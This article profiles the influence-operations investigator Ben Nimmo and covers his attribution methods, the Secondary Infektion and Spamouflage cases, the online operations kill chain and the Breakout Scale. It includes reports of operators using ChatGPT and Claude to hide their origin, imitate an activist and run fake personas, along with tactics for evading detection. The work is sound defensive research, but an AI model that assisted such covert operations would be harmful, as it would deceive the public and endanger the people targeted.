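# Ben Nimmo: influence-operations research from the Atlantic Council to OpenAI

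## Who Ben Nimmo is and where he has worked

Ben Nimmo is an English investigator of influence operations, which are attempts to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a team at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He then led investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media, and threat intelligence at Meta, the owner of Facebook. In February 2024 he joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he is principal investigator on the Intelligence and Investigations team.

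At a public event that OpenAI (2026) held in June, Nimmo explained why an AI company employs someone who hunts fake accounts on social media. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests because they are so dangerous, but a request for a political tweet can be legitimate or part of an influence operation. A voter who likes a candidate but can't find the words might ask ChatGPT for a tweet and post it under her own name. Someone working with Chinese law enforcement might ask for almost the same tweet for a fake account posing as an American to post. Refusing all such requests would shut out everyone who wants help with a political post, which Nimmo called overkill, so OpenAI employs people to find out which users are running an operation. Colleagues of his do the same for scams, terrorism and child safety.

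### What counts as an influence operation

Nimmo thinks the harm in influence operations comes from people hiding who they are. At the same event, he said the classic case, long before AI, was a couple of hundred Russians in a room in St Petersburg running social media accounts while pretending to be Americans. Most of what they posted was opinion, such as that one candidate was better than another. The danger was the false impression that many Americans held those opinions.

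OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations in much the same way, as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The words "or intentions" make this definition rather broad, since taken literally they would cover a politician who posts under her own name and keeps her motives to herself. In practice, OpenAI's cases depend on actors hiding their identity.

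Open propaganda therefore falls outside the definition. OpenAI's investigators said in June that Xi Jinping is welcome to say he dislikes American data centres, but a fake account in which he posed as an American saying so would count. A false rumour also falls outside if the people who pass it on believe it and appear as themselves. An operation that published only true statements would still count if it were deceptive about who was behind it. Ordinary spam is deceptive, but it falls outside because the spammer wants a sale or a click and has no political purpose. The line between spam and influence operations is not always clear. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) lists a spamming network, Bet Bot, among its influence-operation cases, and Spamouflage, the pro-China network that Nimmo exposed in 2019, is named after the spam that camouflaged its political posts.

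An inauthentic account is a social media account that misrepresents who runs it, whether a person or software does the posting. A man in St Petersburg who writes as a mother in Texas is running an inauthentic account. Merely withholding a real name, as a dissident with a pen name does, does not make an account inauthentic. Some operators go further and build a persona, an invented identity with a name and a life story, which they use to post or to approach others. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Iranian operators who invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles under their names. A takedown is a company's removal of an operation's accounts from its service, usually with a public report.

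Attribution is a judgement, made with stated confidence, about who runs an operation. It can be more or less specific, since investigators may know which country the operators are in but not who employs them or, harder still to establish, who pays. In OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a public conversation with the CNN journalist Jim Sciutto, Nimmo gave the example of an operation that OpenAI calls Stop News. It attacks Ukraine and praises Russia's role in Africa, so it looks like the Kremlin's work. But its operators also used ChatGPT to write advertising for small companies in northwestern Russia and for unlicensed online gambling, which a government agency would be unlikely to do. A public relations firm with several clients would explain all of this, though a state could still be the client paying for the political work. Nimmo's rule is that serving a government's interests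 does not prove that the government runs the operation. He also wants investigators to try to disprove their own suspicions, above all by asking whether the suspect could be a real person commenting on their own country for their own reasons.

### From the Baltics to OpenAI

Nimmo learnt the trade through open-source investigation, which uses only what anyone can see online. He had no technical training, having studied medieval languages and literature, and then reported from the Baltic states for Deutsche Presse-Agentur, the German news agency. Zakrzewski's Washington Post profile of October 2024, *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*, traces his interest to 2007, when Russian state broadcasters stoked tensions in Estonia and a drunk rioter smashed his nose as he covered the riots that followed.

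From 2011 to 2014 he was a press officer at NATO, where he specialised in relations with Russia and Ukraine and watched what he calls a constant flow of Russian disinformation. NATO was a party to the dispute, so he learned the subject from a partisan position. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, he began to study influence operations full-time. By late 2016 he was a senior fellow at both the Institute for Statecraft in London and the Atlantic Council, where he had helped found DFRLab.

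In an opinion article for CNN six days before the 2016 US presidential election, Nimmo (2016) argued that Donald Trump was right that someone was trying to rig the vote, but that it was the Kremlin, with Trump as an accomplice "whether or not he realizes it". He wrote that Trump had repeated at least one allegation that began in Kremlin media and had benefited from Kremlin-linked hackers. Nimmo was more careful about social media, where he spoke of "hints". In a passage that Zakrzewski quotes, he wrote that the Kremlin appeared to be trying to shift the debate with a network of bots, which are automated accounts, and "cyborgs", which are only partly automated. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was calling it "crazy" to think that falsehoods on his platform could have influenced the outcome.

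The article's main point has held up. Journalists, researchers and government investigators spent years documenting how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, used ads, posts and videos to try to help elect Trump. The article's emphasis on automation has held up less well. Nimmo stressed it in 2016, but he now describes the troll farm as a room full of people typing. The later investigations showed that Russians tried to influence the vote, but this alone doesn't refute Zuckerberg, because it doesn't show that they succeeded.

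Nimmo also taught himself the technology by studying bots. He told Sciutto at OpenAI's event that from about 2015 he tried to work out from first principles what a Twitter bot was, with only a user's view of the site. He then wrote guides for other beginners on how to spot a fake account, a bot and, later, an AI-generated profile picture. He also wrote about a Russian Twitter account that had posed as an American and fooled Trump's 2016 campaign.

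Profile pictures show how such a check works and how long it lasts. Investigators could once right-click on an account's photo, search for it with Google and find the Instagram user the operator had stolen it from. Around 2018 and 2019, public websites began to offer faces of people who did not exist, made with an AI technique called a generative adversarial network. The search found no original for these. Nimmo was leading what he describes as the first big investigation of a large network that used them, and for about a week the investigators were alarmed. Then they noticed that the eyes were always in the same place, whichever way the head was turned, so they lined up when five of the pictures were laid over one another. A colleague built a tool to find such faces in bulk, and the pictures that had helped operators hide now made their accounts easier to detect.

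Written tells can stop working too. For a few months around the end of 2023, searching for the phrase "as an AI language model" was a good way to find inauthentic accounts, but then the phrase became an internet joke and real people started posting it. A tell only marks an account as worth a closer look, because someone may use a generated face for privacy, and nothing in the picture identifies who chose it.

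In 2017 a bot network impersonated one of Nimmo's co-workers and announced that Nimmo had died. Zakrzewski calls the network Russian but gives no evidence; OpenAI's biography of Nimmo mentions only "an army of Twitter bots". Nimmo then received many death threats in 2018.

By 2019 he was the first head of investigations at Graphika, where he worked on Spamouflage and on Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that relied on forged documents. Facebook hired him in February 2021 to lead its threat investigations worldwide. He left the company, by then renamed Meta, for OpenAI in February 2024.

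He still held the OpenAI post in mid-2026. The company introduced him as principal investigator at its event on 25 June, and Graphika gave him the same title on its staff page that summer. There is less evidence for the following months. OpenAI's August 2026 threat report, which describes misuse the company found and stopped on its own service, lists only the company as author.

### What he could see from each post

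At DFRLab, Nimmo worked with public posts. An investigator can use these to establish that twenty accounts published the same sentence within a minute, or that a supposed Texan makes a Russian speaker's mistakes in English. Any reader can repeat the check, which is the great merit of open-source work. But the investigator cannot see where an operator logs in, which accounts share a phone number or what they send in private messages, and posts that a platform has already deleted may be permanently lost. Outside investigators therefore rely heavily on language, timing and theme to attribute an operation, although theme is a poor guide, as the gambling adverts in the Stop News case suggest.

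Graphika's investigators also relied on open sources, though platforms sometimes gave the firm lists of accounts shortly before a takedown. Nimmo could then start from accounts that a platform had already linked and follow them onto other sites. However, he had to trust the platform's judgment that they were linked, and the lists included only accounts the platform had found and chosen to share.

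At Meta, he had access to the account data itself. Around the 2022 midterm elections, he exposed a network of accounts run from China whose operators posed as liberal Americans in Florida, Texas and California. Other users see only the persona an operator presents, while Meta can also look for technical traces of where the operator connects from and which other accounts the same operator uses. Meta has no comparable data on anything outside its own services, such as accounts on X, an operation's websites, or the office where the operation was planned.

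OpenAI's investigators can see some of what happens in that office. The company's October 2024 report, in a passage CyberScoop attributes to Nimmo and Michael Flossman, says operators mostly used AI in an "intermediate" phase, after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they published anything. At that point, an investigator can see what language a user writes in, when the user is active and what instructions the user gives. In the Russian case of August 2026, OpenAI found users who prompted in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their origin. The platforms that carried those comments received only the finished English text.

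Some operators reveal much more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports suggested at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. OpenAI's investigators then searched the open web and found activity consistent with some of the tactics in the reports. This usefully corroborates part of what the reports described, but people who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate. According to NPR, Russian operatives whose ChatGPT-written reports came to light in October 2026 had taken credit for events they did not cause.

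OpenAI often cannot trace what happens after its model answers. One user, probably working for a Chinese government entity, asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a tool that would monitor Uyghurs by matching travel bookings against lists. Nimmo said at OpenAI's 2025 event that "because of where we sit", the company had no evidence of whether anyone built it. Another operation moved to models from Anthropic, a rival company, after being banned from ChatGPT. Anthropic also banned it, and Nimmo did not know where it went next. OpenAI's data does not cover operations that never use ChatGPT.

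Nimmo's findings at OpenAI are also harder to check. Nobody outside the company can search its users' prompts, and OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so readers have to trust his findings in a way they never had to at DFRLab. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told Zakrzewski that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and has "certain incentives to downplay the impact". Linvill is questioning Nimmo's motives, and Zakrzewski doesn't quote him disputing any particular finding. The objection is still fair, and Nimmo's good reputation isn't enough to answer it. Evidence from other organisations can do more to show whether his findings are right.

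OpenAI has depended on evidence from social media platforms and open-source researchers from the start. In its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, it credited their years of detailed reporting with helping to make its investigations possible. That August, Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation, STORM-2035. Using Microsoft's report, OpenAI found related ChatGPT accounts and discovered that the same people were generating posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI shared this with other companies, and Meta publicly confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian operation that had targeted users in Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

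## How he exposed Russian and Chinese operations before OpenAI

### From an odd post to a named operation

In *Network analysis and attribution*, a handbook chapter from his time at Graphika, Nimmo explains that the first clue is the hardest to find. It often comes as a tip from a worried user or, more rarely, from a platform. He advises investigators without a tip to look for something incongruous and take the time to ask why it is there. One of his examples is an anonymous website about American foreign policy that was registered to the finance department of a Russian military district.

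The investigator then looks at who set up the account or site, how it behaves and what it publishes, to find a combination of traits unusual enough to pick out other accounts in the same operation. Mistakes are useful for this. One suspected Russian article about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury called the city "Solsbury". A search for the misspelling returned far fewer pages than a search for the correct name, and more of them were worth following up. Sharing an operation's posts is only weak evidence against an account, because operators want real people to share them. Nimmo therefore gives each account its own confidence level (high, moderate or low) and writes down his reasons. He also saves copies early, because operators tend to delete material after exposure.

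An investigator who has linked fifty accounts in this way may still not know who runs them. People often confuse three findings that need separate evidence: that accounts are inauthentic, that they are coordinated, and that a particular state runs them. A false biography can show that an account is inauthentic, but it doesn't show coordination, because someone acting alone can invent one. If dozens of accounts post the same videos in the same order, someone is probably coordinating them, but the coordinator could be an advertising firm or a group of volunteers. To show that a state is responsible, investigators usually need technical records that often only the platforms can see.

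Nimmo writes that open sources can seldom establish who is behind an operation. In one case, a large network of websites kept copying articles from Iranian government sources without credit. He thought this was enough to attribute the network to pro-Iranian actors, but not to the Iranian government.

### A British man mistaken for a Russian troll

His work had not always kept these findings apart. After Britain accused Russia of poisoning Skripal in March 2018, DFRLab studied Twitter accounts that disputed the charge. One of them, @Ian56789, had about 32,000 followers. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018) gave several reasons for suspicion. The profile picture showed the male model David Gandy. The user claimed to have voted in the 2012 US election, but also to be a Briton planning to move to America in 2013. On the day the Russian opposition politician Boris Nemtsov was murdered, the user had suggested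 in a blog post that the CIA might be behind it. The St Petersburg troll farm had orders to post heavily about the murder that day. DFRLab said it was unclear whether the user was merely a pro-Kremlin troll or part of an organised effort, but thought the Nemtsov post "suggested the latter".

Nimmo told *Disinfo News*, from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, that the account "ticks all the right boxes". He also pointed to its mix of British and American spelling.

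That April the British government briefed selected journalists on Russian activity online and named the account, and some newspapers called it a Russian bot. The user, a British man who gave his name as Ian, then appeared on Sky News. Nimmo conceded the point to VOA: "Not, as I suspected, a troll factory account. But a troll." DFRLab added a note to its article saying that a Kremlin operation did not appear to run the account directly.

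Nimmo was not responsible for the word "bot". Before the interview, he had said that an account that argues with people probably isn't a bot, and afterwards he complained that the label had given the man a propaganda win. Channel 4's *How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots* found that the newspaper stories were based mainly on the government's own research, though the Atlantic Council's work may have contributed to that research. A week after the interview, *The Guardian* replaced "bot" with "account" in its story, according to News Sniffer (2018), which tracks changes to news articles.

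But he was wrong to suspect the troll farm of running the account. Nearly everything on DFRLab's list fits an opinionated man using a pseudonym as well as it fits a paid troll. People who believe the Kremlin's account of events post about the topics the Kremlin cares about and talk to others who agree with them. DFRLab had good evidence that the profile was misleading, but very little evidence that anyone was directing the account.

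The same article has a similar weakness in its discussion of a British user's Twitter poll about the poisoning. DFRLab found that Russian-language and pro-Kremlin accounts had retweeted the poll, and thought it "legitimate to assume" that they had also voted in it. One of the most important retweeters appeared to be the concert pianist Valentina Lisitsa, posting under her own name.

### Secondary Infektion and the UK trade leaks

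Nimmo had much better evidence in the case of Secondary Infektion. In May 2019 Facebook exposed a small cluster of accounts that it had traced to Russia using technical signals. It had already told DFRLab about 21 of them. DFRLab's *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019) followed the operation across dozens of sites and found false stories based on forged documents, "possibly" the work of an intelligence agency.

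The accounts gave almost no personal details. An operator typically opened one, published a single article the same day and never used it again. On Reddit, the user McDownes posted an article just over a minute after joining and then stopped posting. One such account means little, but hundreds of them followed the same pattern, so investigators could search for it.

In October 2019 a Reddit user called Gregoratior posted unredacted papers from trade talks between Britain and the United States. Few people noticed, even after a Twitter account called @gregoratior sent the Reddit link to senior British politicians, journalists and the American actress Bette Midler. In November Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, presented the papers at a news conference. Labour used them to argue that a trade deal would put the National Health Service at risk, and they became a major issue in the general election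 of 12 December.

Nimmo investigated the accounts that had spread the papers before Corbyn had them. According to the Press Herald, Gregoratior made grammatical errors similar to those in Secondary Infektion's posts. Secondary Infektion's writers misused "the", as in "first the Europe, then the world", and misordered words in questions, as in "Why the truth is concealed?" Russian speakers often make these mistakes, but so do speakers of other languages, and Nimmo's team later described such errors as "wholly insufficient" for attribution on their own. The anonymous accounts also appeared and posted in ways that resembled Secondary Infektion.

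On 2 December, ten days before the vote, Nimmo (2019) wrote in *UK Trade Leaks* that the similarities were "too close to be simply a coincidence" but not enough to attribute the operation conclusively. Secondary Infektion's operators might have returned, or someone might have imitated them. Imitation was plausible because DFRLab had published a description of their methods in June.

Four days later Reddit, acting on information from Graphika, banned 61 accounts and one forum, or subreddit. Nimmo (2019) reported in *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion* that twelve of the accounts had helped to spread the trade papers and that many of the others were new to investigators. Reddit's decision made it less likely that an imitator was responsible, because a company can check its own records for links that an imitator could not have copied from public posts. Reddit relied on others for the attribution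 to Russia, however, calling the accounts part of a campaign "that has been reported as originating from Russia". That attribution still depended heavily on Facebook's technical signals, which outsiders could not examine.

James Pamment and Victoria Smith complain that platforms usually name a culprit but rarely share the evidence. Their study is summarised in *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats. Nimmo was also a little less cautious than usual when he wrote in the handbook chapter that the accounts spreading the papers "exactly matched" Secondary Infektion's signature of a single post followed by silence. That is too strong, at least for @gregoratior, which tweeted at one public figure after another.

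The British government later backed the link to Russia, which Corbyn had called a "conspiracy theory" (The Moscow Times, 2020). In July 2020 the UK Government (2020) told Parliament it was "almost certain" that Russian actors had tried to interfere in the election by amplifying the papers online. In December 2023, in *UK exposes attempted Russian cyber interference in politics and democratic processes*, it blamed the theft on Star Blizzard, a group run by officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. The government also blamed Star Blizzard for a 2018 hack of the Institute for Statecraft, where Nimmo had been a fellow.

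The government published no detailed evidence with either statement, and neither mentions Secondary Infektion. Different people may have stolen and posted the papers, so naming the hackers does not show who ran Secondary Infektion.

By June 2020, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues had traced the operation back to January 2014 and found at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms (*Exposing Secondary Infektion*, 2020). They also identified more than 250 suspected forgeries, some of them careless. To fake a blog post by the Swedish politician Carl Bildt, the forgers had apparently pasted their own text about a Swedish election into a screenshot of his blog but left his original headline about Syria. The operators chose targets that closely fitted Russian foreign policy. For example, they began attacking Turkey about a week after it shot down a Russian jet in November 2015.

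Almost nobody read this material. The operators abandoned each account after one post, which hid their tracks well but kept them from building a following. Users who came across the stories sometimes mocked them or called the posters Russian trolls. Only the trade papers, which were apparently genuine, really entered mainstream debate. Nimmo and colleagues could not explain why the operators had carried on for six years. One suggestion was that they had to meet posting quotas, whether or not anyone read the posts.

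The investigators kept only items they could tie to the operation with high confidence, based on traits such as short-lived accounts and forged documents. This protected against the mistake DFRLab had made with @Ian56789. It also limits what the figures can show about the operation's habits. If the same people ran longer-lived accounts with real followers, the investigators would have been less likely to recognise them.

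### Spamouflage

Nimmo's team found Spamouflage by following up a Twitter takedown. In August 2019 Twitter removed accounts that it linked to the Chinese state, then published more than 3.5 million of their tweets. Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) noticed in *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* that several of the accounts kept linking to Rumor Shredder, a YouTube channel that mostly attacked the exiled Chinese billionaire Guo Wengui.

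They searched YouTube for one of the channel's headlines and found seven other accounts that had posted the same video in late October 2018. Four had posted only a two-second clip, probably because someone had programmed them badly. Two of those had also posted the same videos as each other in the same order. They then searched for the video's link and found similar accounts on Twitter and Facebook.

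The operators mixed attacks on Guo and the Hong Kong protesters with posts about cats, dancing, recipes and landscapes. Many of their accounts seemed to be second-hand. One YouTube channel, Michael Welsh, had more than 796,000 views, almost all for episodes of the 1970s British sitcom *The Good Life*. After more than two years without posting, it published a video in June 2019 urging Hong Kongers to support the extradition law that had set off the protests. That video got 45 views. The channel's viewers had come for the sitcom, and the operators often did nothing to reach people interested in Chinese politics. Many posts had no hashtags and mentioned no other users.

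This was strong evidence that the network was inauthentic and coordinated, but not that a state controlled it. The investigators thought the network was meant to support the Chinese government. They could not tell whether Rumor Shredder's own operators or unaffiliated supporters controlled the YouTube accounts.

Spamouflage survived repeated takedowns because its accounts were easy to replace. Platforms sometimes removed them within hours of a post, and the operators set up or bought more. In *Spamouflage Breakout*, Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng counted more than 1,400 different videos from February 2020 to January 2021. Some responded to the news in less than a day.

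The operators also learned to bring back personas that had worked. One of these, He Jingrun, used a stolen photograph of a young woman. Twitter suspended the account in early January 2021, and later that month the persona returned on a new account and complained that Twitter had refused to restore the old one. By then, Chinese diplomats, Venezuela's foreign minister and Huawei's European branch had shared posts from a few Spamouflage personas, though Nimmo and colleagues found no sign that they knew the accounts were fake.

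Other networks were detectable because their operators took shortcuts when mass-producing profiles. One that Graphika exposed had filled its profiles with text from *Dracula*, which is rare enough in profiles to suggest that the accounts have a common maker. The AI-generated faces of 2019, which all had their eyes in the same position, are weaker evidence of a link because anyone could get one from a public website.

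### What Meta's records added

At Meta, Nimmo's team could use the company's own records to say more about who was behind a network. In September 2022 Meta announced that it had taken down the China-based network whose operators had posed as liberal Americans. The network was small, with 81 Facebook accounts, eight pages, one group and two Instagram accounts, and only about 20 accounts followed the pages. The operators mostly posted during the Chinese working day, when Americans were asleep. Meta said the operators were in China but did not name an organisation.

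Spamouflage was far larger. In its August 2023 threat report, Meta said it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts, and found the operation on more than 50 platforms. About 560,000 accounts followed the pages, but Meta thought the operators had probably bought some of the pages from spammers, with their fake followers. Meta also linked the operation to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Graphika had been unable to establish this link from public posts, and outsiders could not check it against Meta's records.

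### The online operations kill chain

Investigators at Meta also pursued hackers, scammers and human traffickers, who, like people running influence operations, have to get online, obtain accounts and avoid being caught. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) proposed a single model for describing all these operations. They called it the online operations kill chain, after a cybersecurity model that breaks a hack into steps so that defenders can interrupt it. Their version has ten phases. They use "assets" to mean anything an operation controls, from an email address to an office.

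| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | The St Petersburg troll farm rented offices in 2013. |
| 2. Disguising assets | Operators gave inauthentic accounts AI-generated profile pictures. |
| 3. Gathering information | The troll farm tracked the size and activity of American social media groups. |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | A Mexican operator used a spreadsheet to run automated Twitter posts. |
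| 5. Testing platform defences | Russian military intelligence sent test phishing emails in 2016. |
| 6. Evading detection | Anti-vaccine activists wrote "vaxcin" for the French "vaccin". |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Secondary Infektion posted about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. |
| 8. Targeted engagement | Iranian operators used hashtags about Scottish independence. |
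| 9. Compromising assets | The Ghostwriter operation used hacked email to take over social media accounts. |
| 10. Enabling longevity | A Spamouflage persona returned with the message "This is my new account". |

An operation may skip some phases. They are listed in order so that defenders can find the earliest point at which they could stop it. If an operation registers its accounts with an obscure email provider and gives them AI-generated faces, a platform that learns to detect this combination may be able to remove new accounts before they post. If investigators then see the same kind of faces in harassment and spying cases, detecting the faces becomes a higher priority than detecting the email provider. Teams at different companies can also compare their findings phase by phase.

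Nimmo and Hutchins are too optimistic when they write that disrupting one tactic can disrupt a whole operation. Spamouflage's operators kept replacing the accounts that platforms removed. When Meta blocked websites belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European news outlets, the operators created hundreds of new domains. Operators can also adapt so that a clue disappears. For its 2020 website, PeaceData, the troll farm recruited native-language writers who did not know whom they were working for, so investigators could not count on the kind of language errors that had helped with the trade leaks.

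The paper applies the kill chain to three past operations that were already public. These examples show how to use it, but not whether it helps anyone catch an operation sooner. Nimmo and Hutchins limit it to tactics that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and leave out strategic goals, which investigators can only guess at. They count any attempt to interact with outsiders as engagement, even if nobody responds, so the kill chain does not measure how far an operation spreads.

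## The Breakout Scale, his measure of an operation's reach

Journalists and politicians want to know whether an influence operation made a difference, but the investigator who found it can rarely tell them, because usually nobody surveyed the audience beforehand and the operators have not announced their goals. The investigator still has to decide quickly whether to publish, whom to warn and which of two leads to follow first. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, Nimmo proposed basing these decisions on evidence that is available as soon as someone posts it and that others can check.

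Nimmo modelled the scale's six categories on those for tropical storms. An investigator using the scale asks how many communities have seen an operation's content and how many platforms it has appeared on. Nimmo defined both terms in a 2022 essay for Jackson and Smith's *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations*, a Carnegie collection. A community, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper, is a self-defined group of like-minded people who get content from a common source. Platforms include social media, traditional media, the public statements of celebrities and, in rare cases, real-world events such as the distribution of Biden-themed toilet paper in Times Square.

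| Category | What puts an operation there | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | Its content stays in one community on one platform. | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| Two | Its content stays in one community but appears on several platforms, or reaches several communities on one platform. | The St Petersburg troll farm's Instagram memes of October 2019 |
| Three | Its content reaches several communities on several social media platforms. | The American conspiracy theories Pizzagate and QAnon, before the mainstream media reported them |
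| Four | Mainstream media report its content uncritically. | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two of the troll farm's tweets |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it. | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
| Six | 2020 version: it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. 2022 version: it directly affects offline events, laws, government policy or relations between states, or there is a credible risk that it will. | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles |

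Nimmo applies the scale to QAnon, many of whose believers post under their own names, so he evidently doesn't reserve it for deceptive accounts. He uses it to track where content goes, regardless of who spreads it.

A large number of followers or posts doesn't by itself put an operation in a higher category. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if nobody outside its circle shares its posts, because it isn't winning over new people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation, traced to a French advertising agency, that used Anthropic's model Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little engagement from real people and put the operation in Category Two.

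Nimmo ranks celebrities above the mainstream media because a candidate who repeats a story will probably get many outlets to cover it at once, and a pop star can carry it to people who aren't interested in the news. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but some influencers reach fewer people than a national newspaper.

The categories also help investigators decide how to respond. Nimmo suggests that they might keep watching a Category One or Two operation until they are confident who runs it. For a Category Three operation, it may be best to tell the platforms but not yet the public, since careless press coverage could push it into Category Four. An operation that has reached Category Five or Six is more likely to merit immediate exposure.

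### How one operation moves between categories

Nimmo finds the scale easiest to apply to single moments, such as the release of a leak. He treats a long campaign as a series of moments with separate ratings, which can rise and fall.

Spamouflage spent most of its time in Category Two. In November 2020 it posted a video headlined "Humanitariandisaster,theU S epidemiccontinuestodeteriorate" on YouTube, on a Facebook page with no followers, and on Twitter, where a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures retweeted one another and nobody else joined in. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted another of its videos, about what had happened to the United States in the pandemic, to his 1.7 million followers, which made it a Category Five moment. Nimmo also placed Spamouflage in Category Three for late 2020, when influencers in several countries began to pick up its posts.

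Secondary Infektion was nearly always in Category Two as well, because it posted on hundreds of platforms and almost nobody responded. It jumped to Category Five when Jeremy Corbyn presented the leaked trade papers. Nimmo takes this as a reason to study failing operations closely, since investigators could recognise Secondary Infektion in 2019 only because others had already described its habits.

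The St Petersburg troll farm moved down the scale from Six, Nimmo's rating for 2016. In May of that year it organised two opposing protests at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston, a tactic he gives as an example of a credible risk. The *Los Angeles Times* article gave it a Category Four moment in 2017. By October 2019 its memes were reaching supporters of Black Lives Matter, gun-rights supporters and conservatives, among others, but only on Instagram, so he rated that operation Two.

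Nimmo put Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation that imitated real news sites, in Category Four because Reuters had repeated its invented story that six Arab countries wanted FIFA to take the 2022 World Cup away from Qatar. He put DCLeaks, a website that Russian military intelligence used to publish hacked American emails, in Category Six. The leaks of Democratic emails in the summer of 2016 led the chair of the party's national committee to resign.

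For the first five categories, an investigator only has to observe who shared what. Category Six often requires a judgement about cause, which the scale was meant to avoid. The resignation is an easy case, because it came within days of the emails' publication. But Nimmo also gives a Six to the storming of the US Congress on 6 January 2021, which followed a long run of false claims about electoral fraud. Donald Trump and many of his supporters made those claims openly, and it is hard to say what any covert operation added.

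### Reach is not persuasion

*Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, Brookings' page for a recorded interview, presents the scale as a way to measure an operation's impact without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour. By contrast, *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing what people did with an estimate of what they would have done without the operation. It treats views, shares and networks as useful only if they help with that estimate.

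SKEMA Publika is right about the word "impact". Corbyn's news conference would rate a Five regardless of how many votes, if any, the trade papers changed. But in the days before the election, no investigator could have run the study SKEMA Publika wants, and a measure of reach was still useful for deciding how urgent the case was.

Nimmo has become more careful to distinguish potential impact from actual impact. In 2020 he wrote that investigators could use the scale to compare the "probable impact" of operations. By 2022 he was deliberately writing "potential impact", and said that measuring actual impact would take later analysis of much larger data sets. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, a comparison of six frameworks, found that most blur the line between potential impact and real effects. Anthropic's 2026 report also blurs this line. Under the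 heading "How we measure reach", the company says it applies the scale to "accurately evaluate the impact" of each operation.

The scale is based on the principle that an operation can affect an audience only if that audience sees its content. Nimmo writes that a lack of exposure indicates failure, though exposure doesn't prove success. A low rating should therefore be more informative than a high one. This reasoning holds for Secondary Infektion's forgeries, which were useless if nobody read them, but not for operators who want to reach only a few people.

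OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes operators who prompted ChatGPT in Chinese and ran X accounts that posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. Only one account had many followers, about 17,000, and its history suggested that someone had taken over an old account. OpenAI put the public posts at the low end of Category Two. But the same people had ChatGPT translate offers of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, and offers to buy classified documents. They also polished letters to a US senator about a nomination, though OpenAI could not confirm that they sent any. OpenAI said it had too little evidence to assess the impact of the covert work.

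Buying documents is espionage, so a scale for influence operations need not cover it. The letters are a harder problem because, if they had changed the senator's vote, the operation would have affected American politics by persuading one person. The vote would count as Category Six if investigators found out about it, but they might see only some unpopular posts on X.

An operation with a low rating can also do serious harm. Anthropic's 2026 report covers an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. The operators also profiled people inside Iran by details including city, occupation and arrest history. Anthropic rated the operation Two because its content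 spread through its own media and amplifier accounts. That rating is fair, but it doesn't measure the danger to an Iranian whose arrest record and private opinions are in someone's file. Harassment of a single dissident could score even lower, at One, even if it terrified the victim.

The 2020 version could also overrate an operation, since a bot that posted a call for violence nobody read would have ranked alongside DCLeaks. Nimmo largely fixed this in 2022 by requiring a credible risk. Operators must now show both intent and apparent ability in a detailed and specific way, so generic threats no longer count. Category Six still mixes severity with reach, though, because a credible threat belongs there even if it has hardly spread.

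The scale also cannot measure cumulative effect, as Nimmo conceded in 2020. It rates a campaign at individual moments and provides no way to combine those ratings. An operation could stay in Category Two for ten years while gradually persuading its few regular readers.

### Proposals to add to the scale

Anthropic raised a version of this objection after finding an operation that seemed to aim for slow, cumulative influence. Its report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator used Claude to write comments and to decide when each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post. The accounts promoted moderate political views and engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Nothing went viral, but the operator was apparently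 after sustained engagement.

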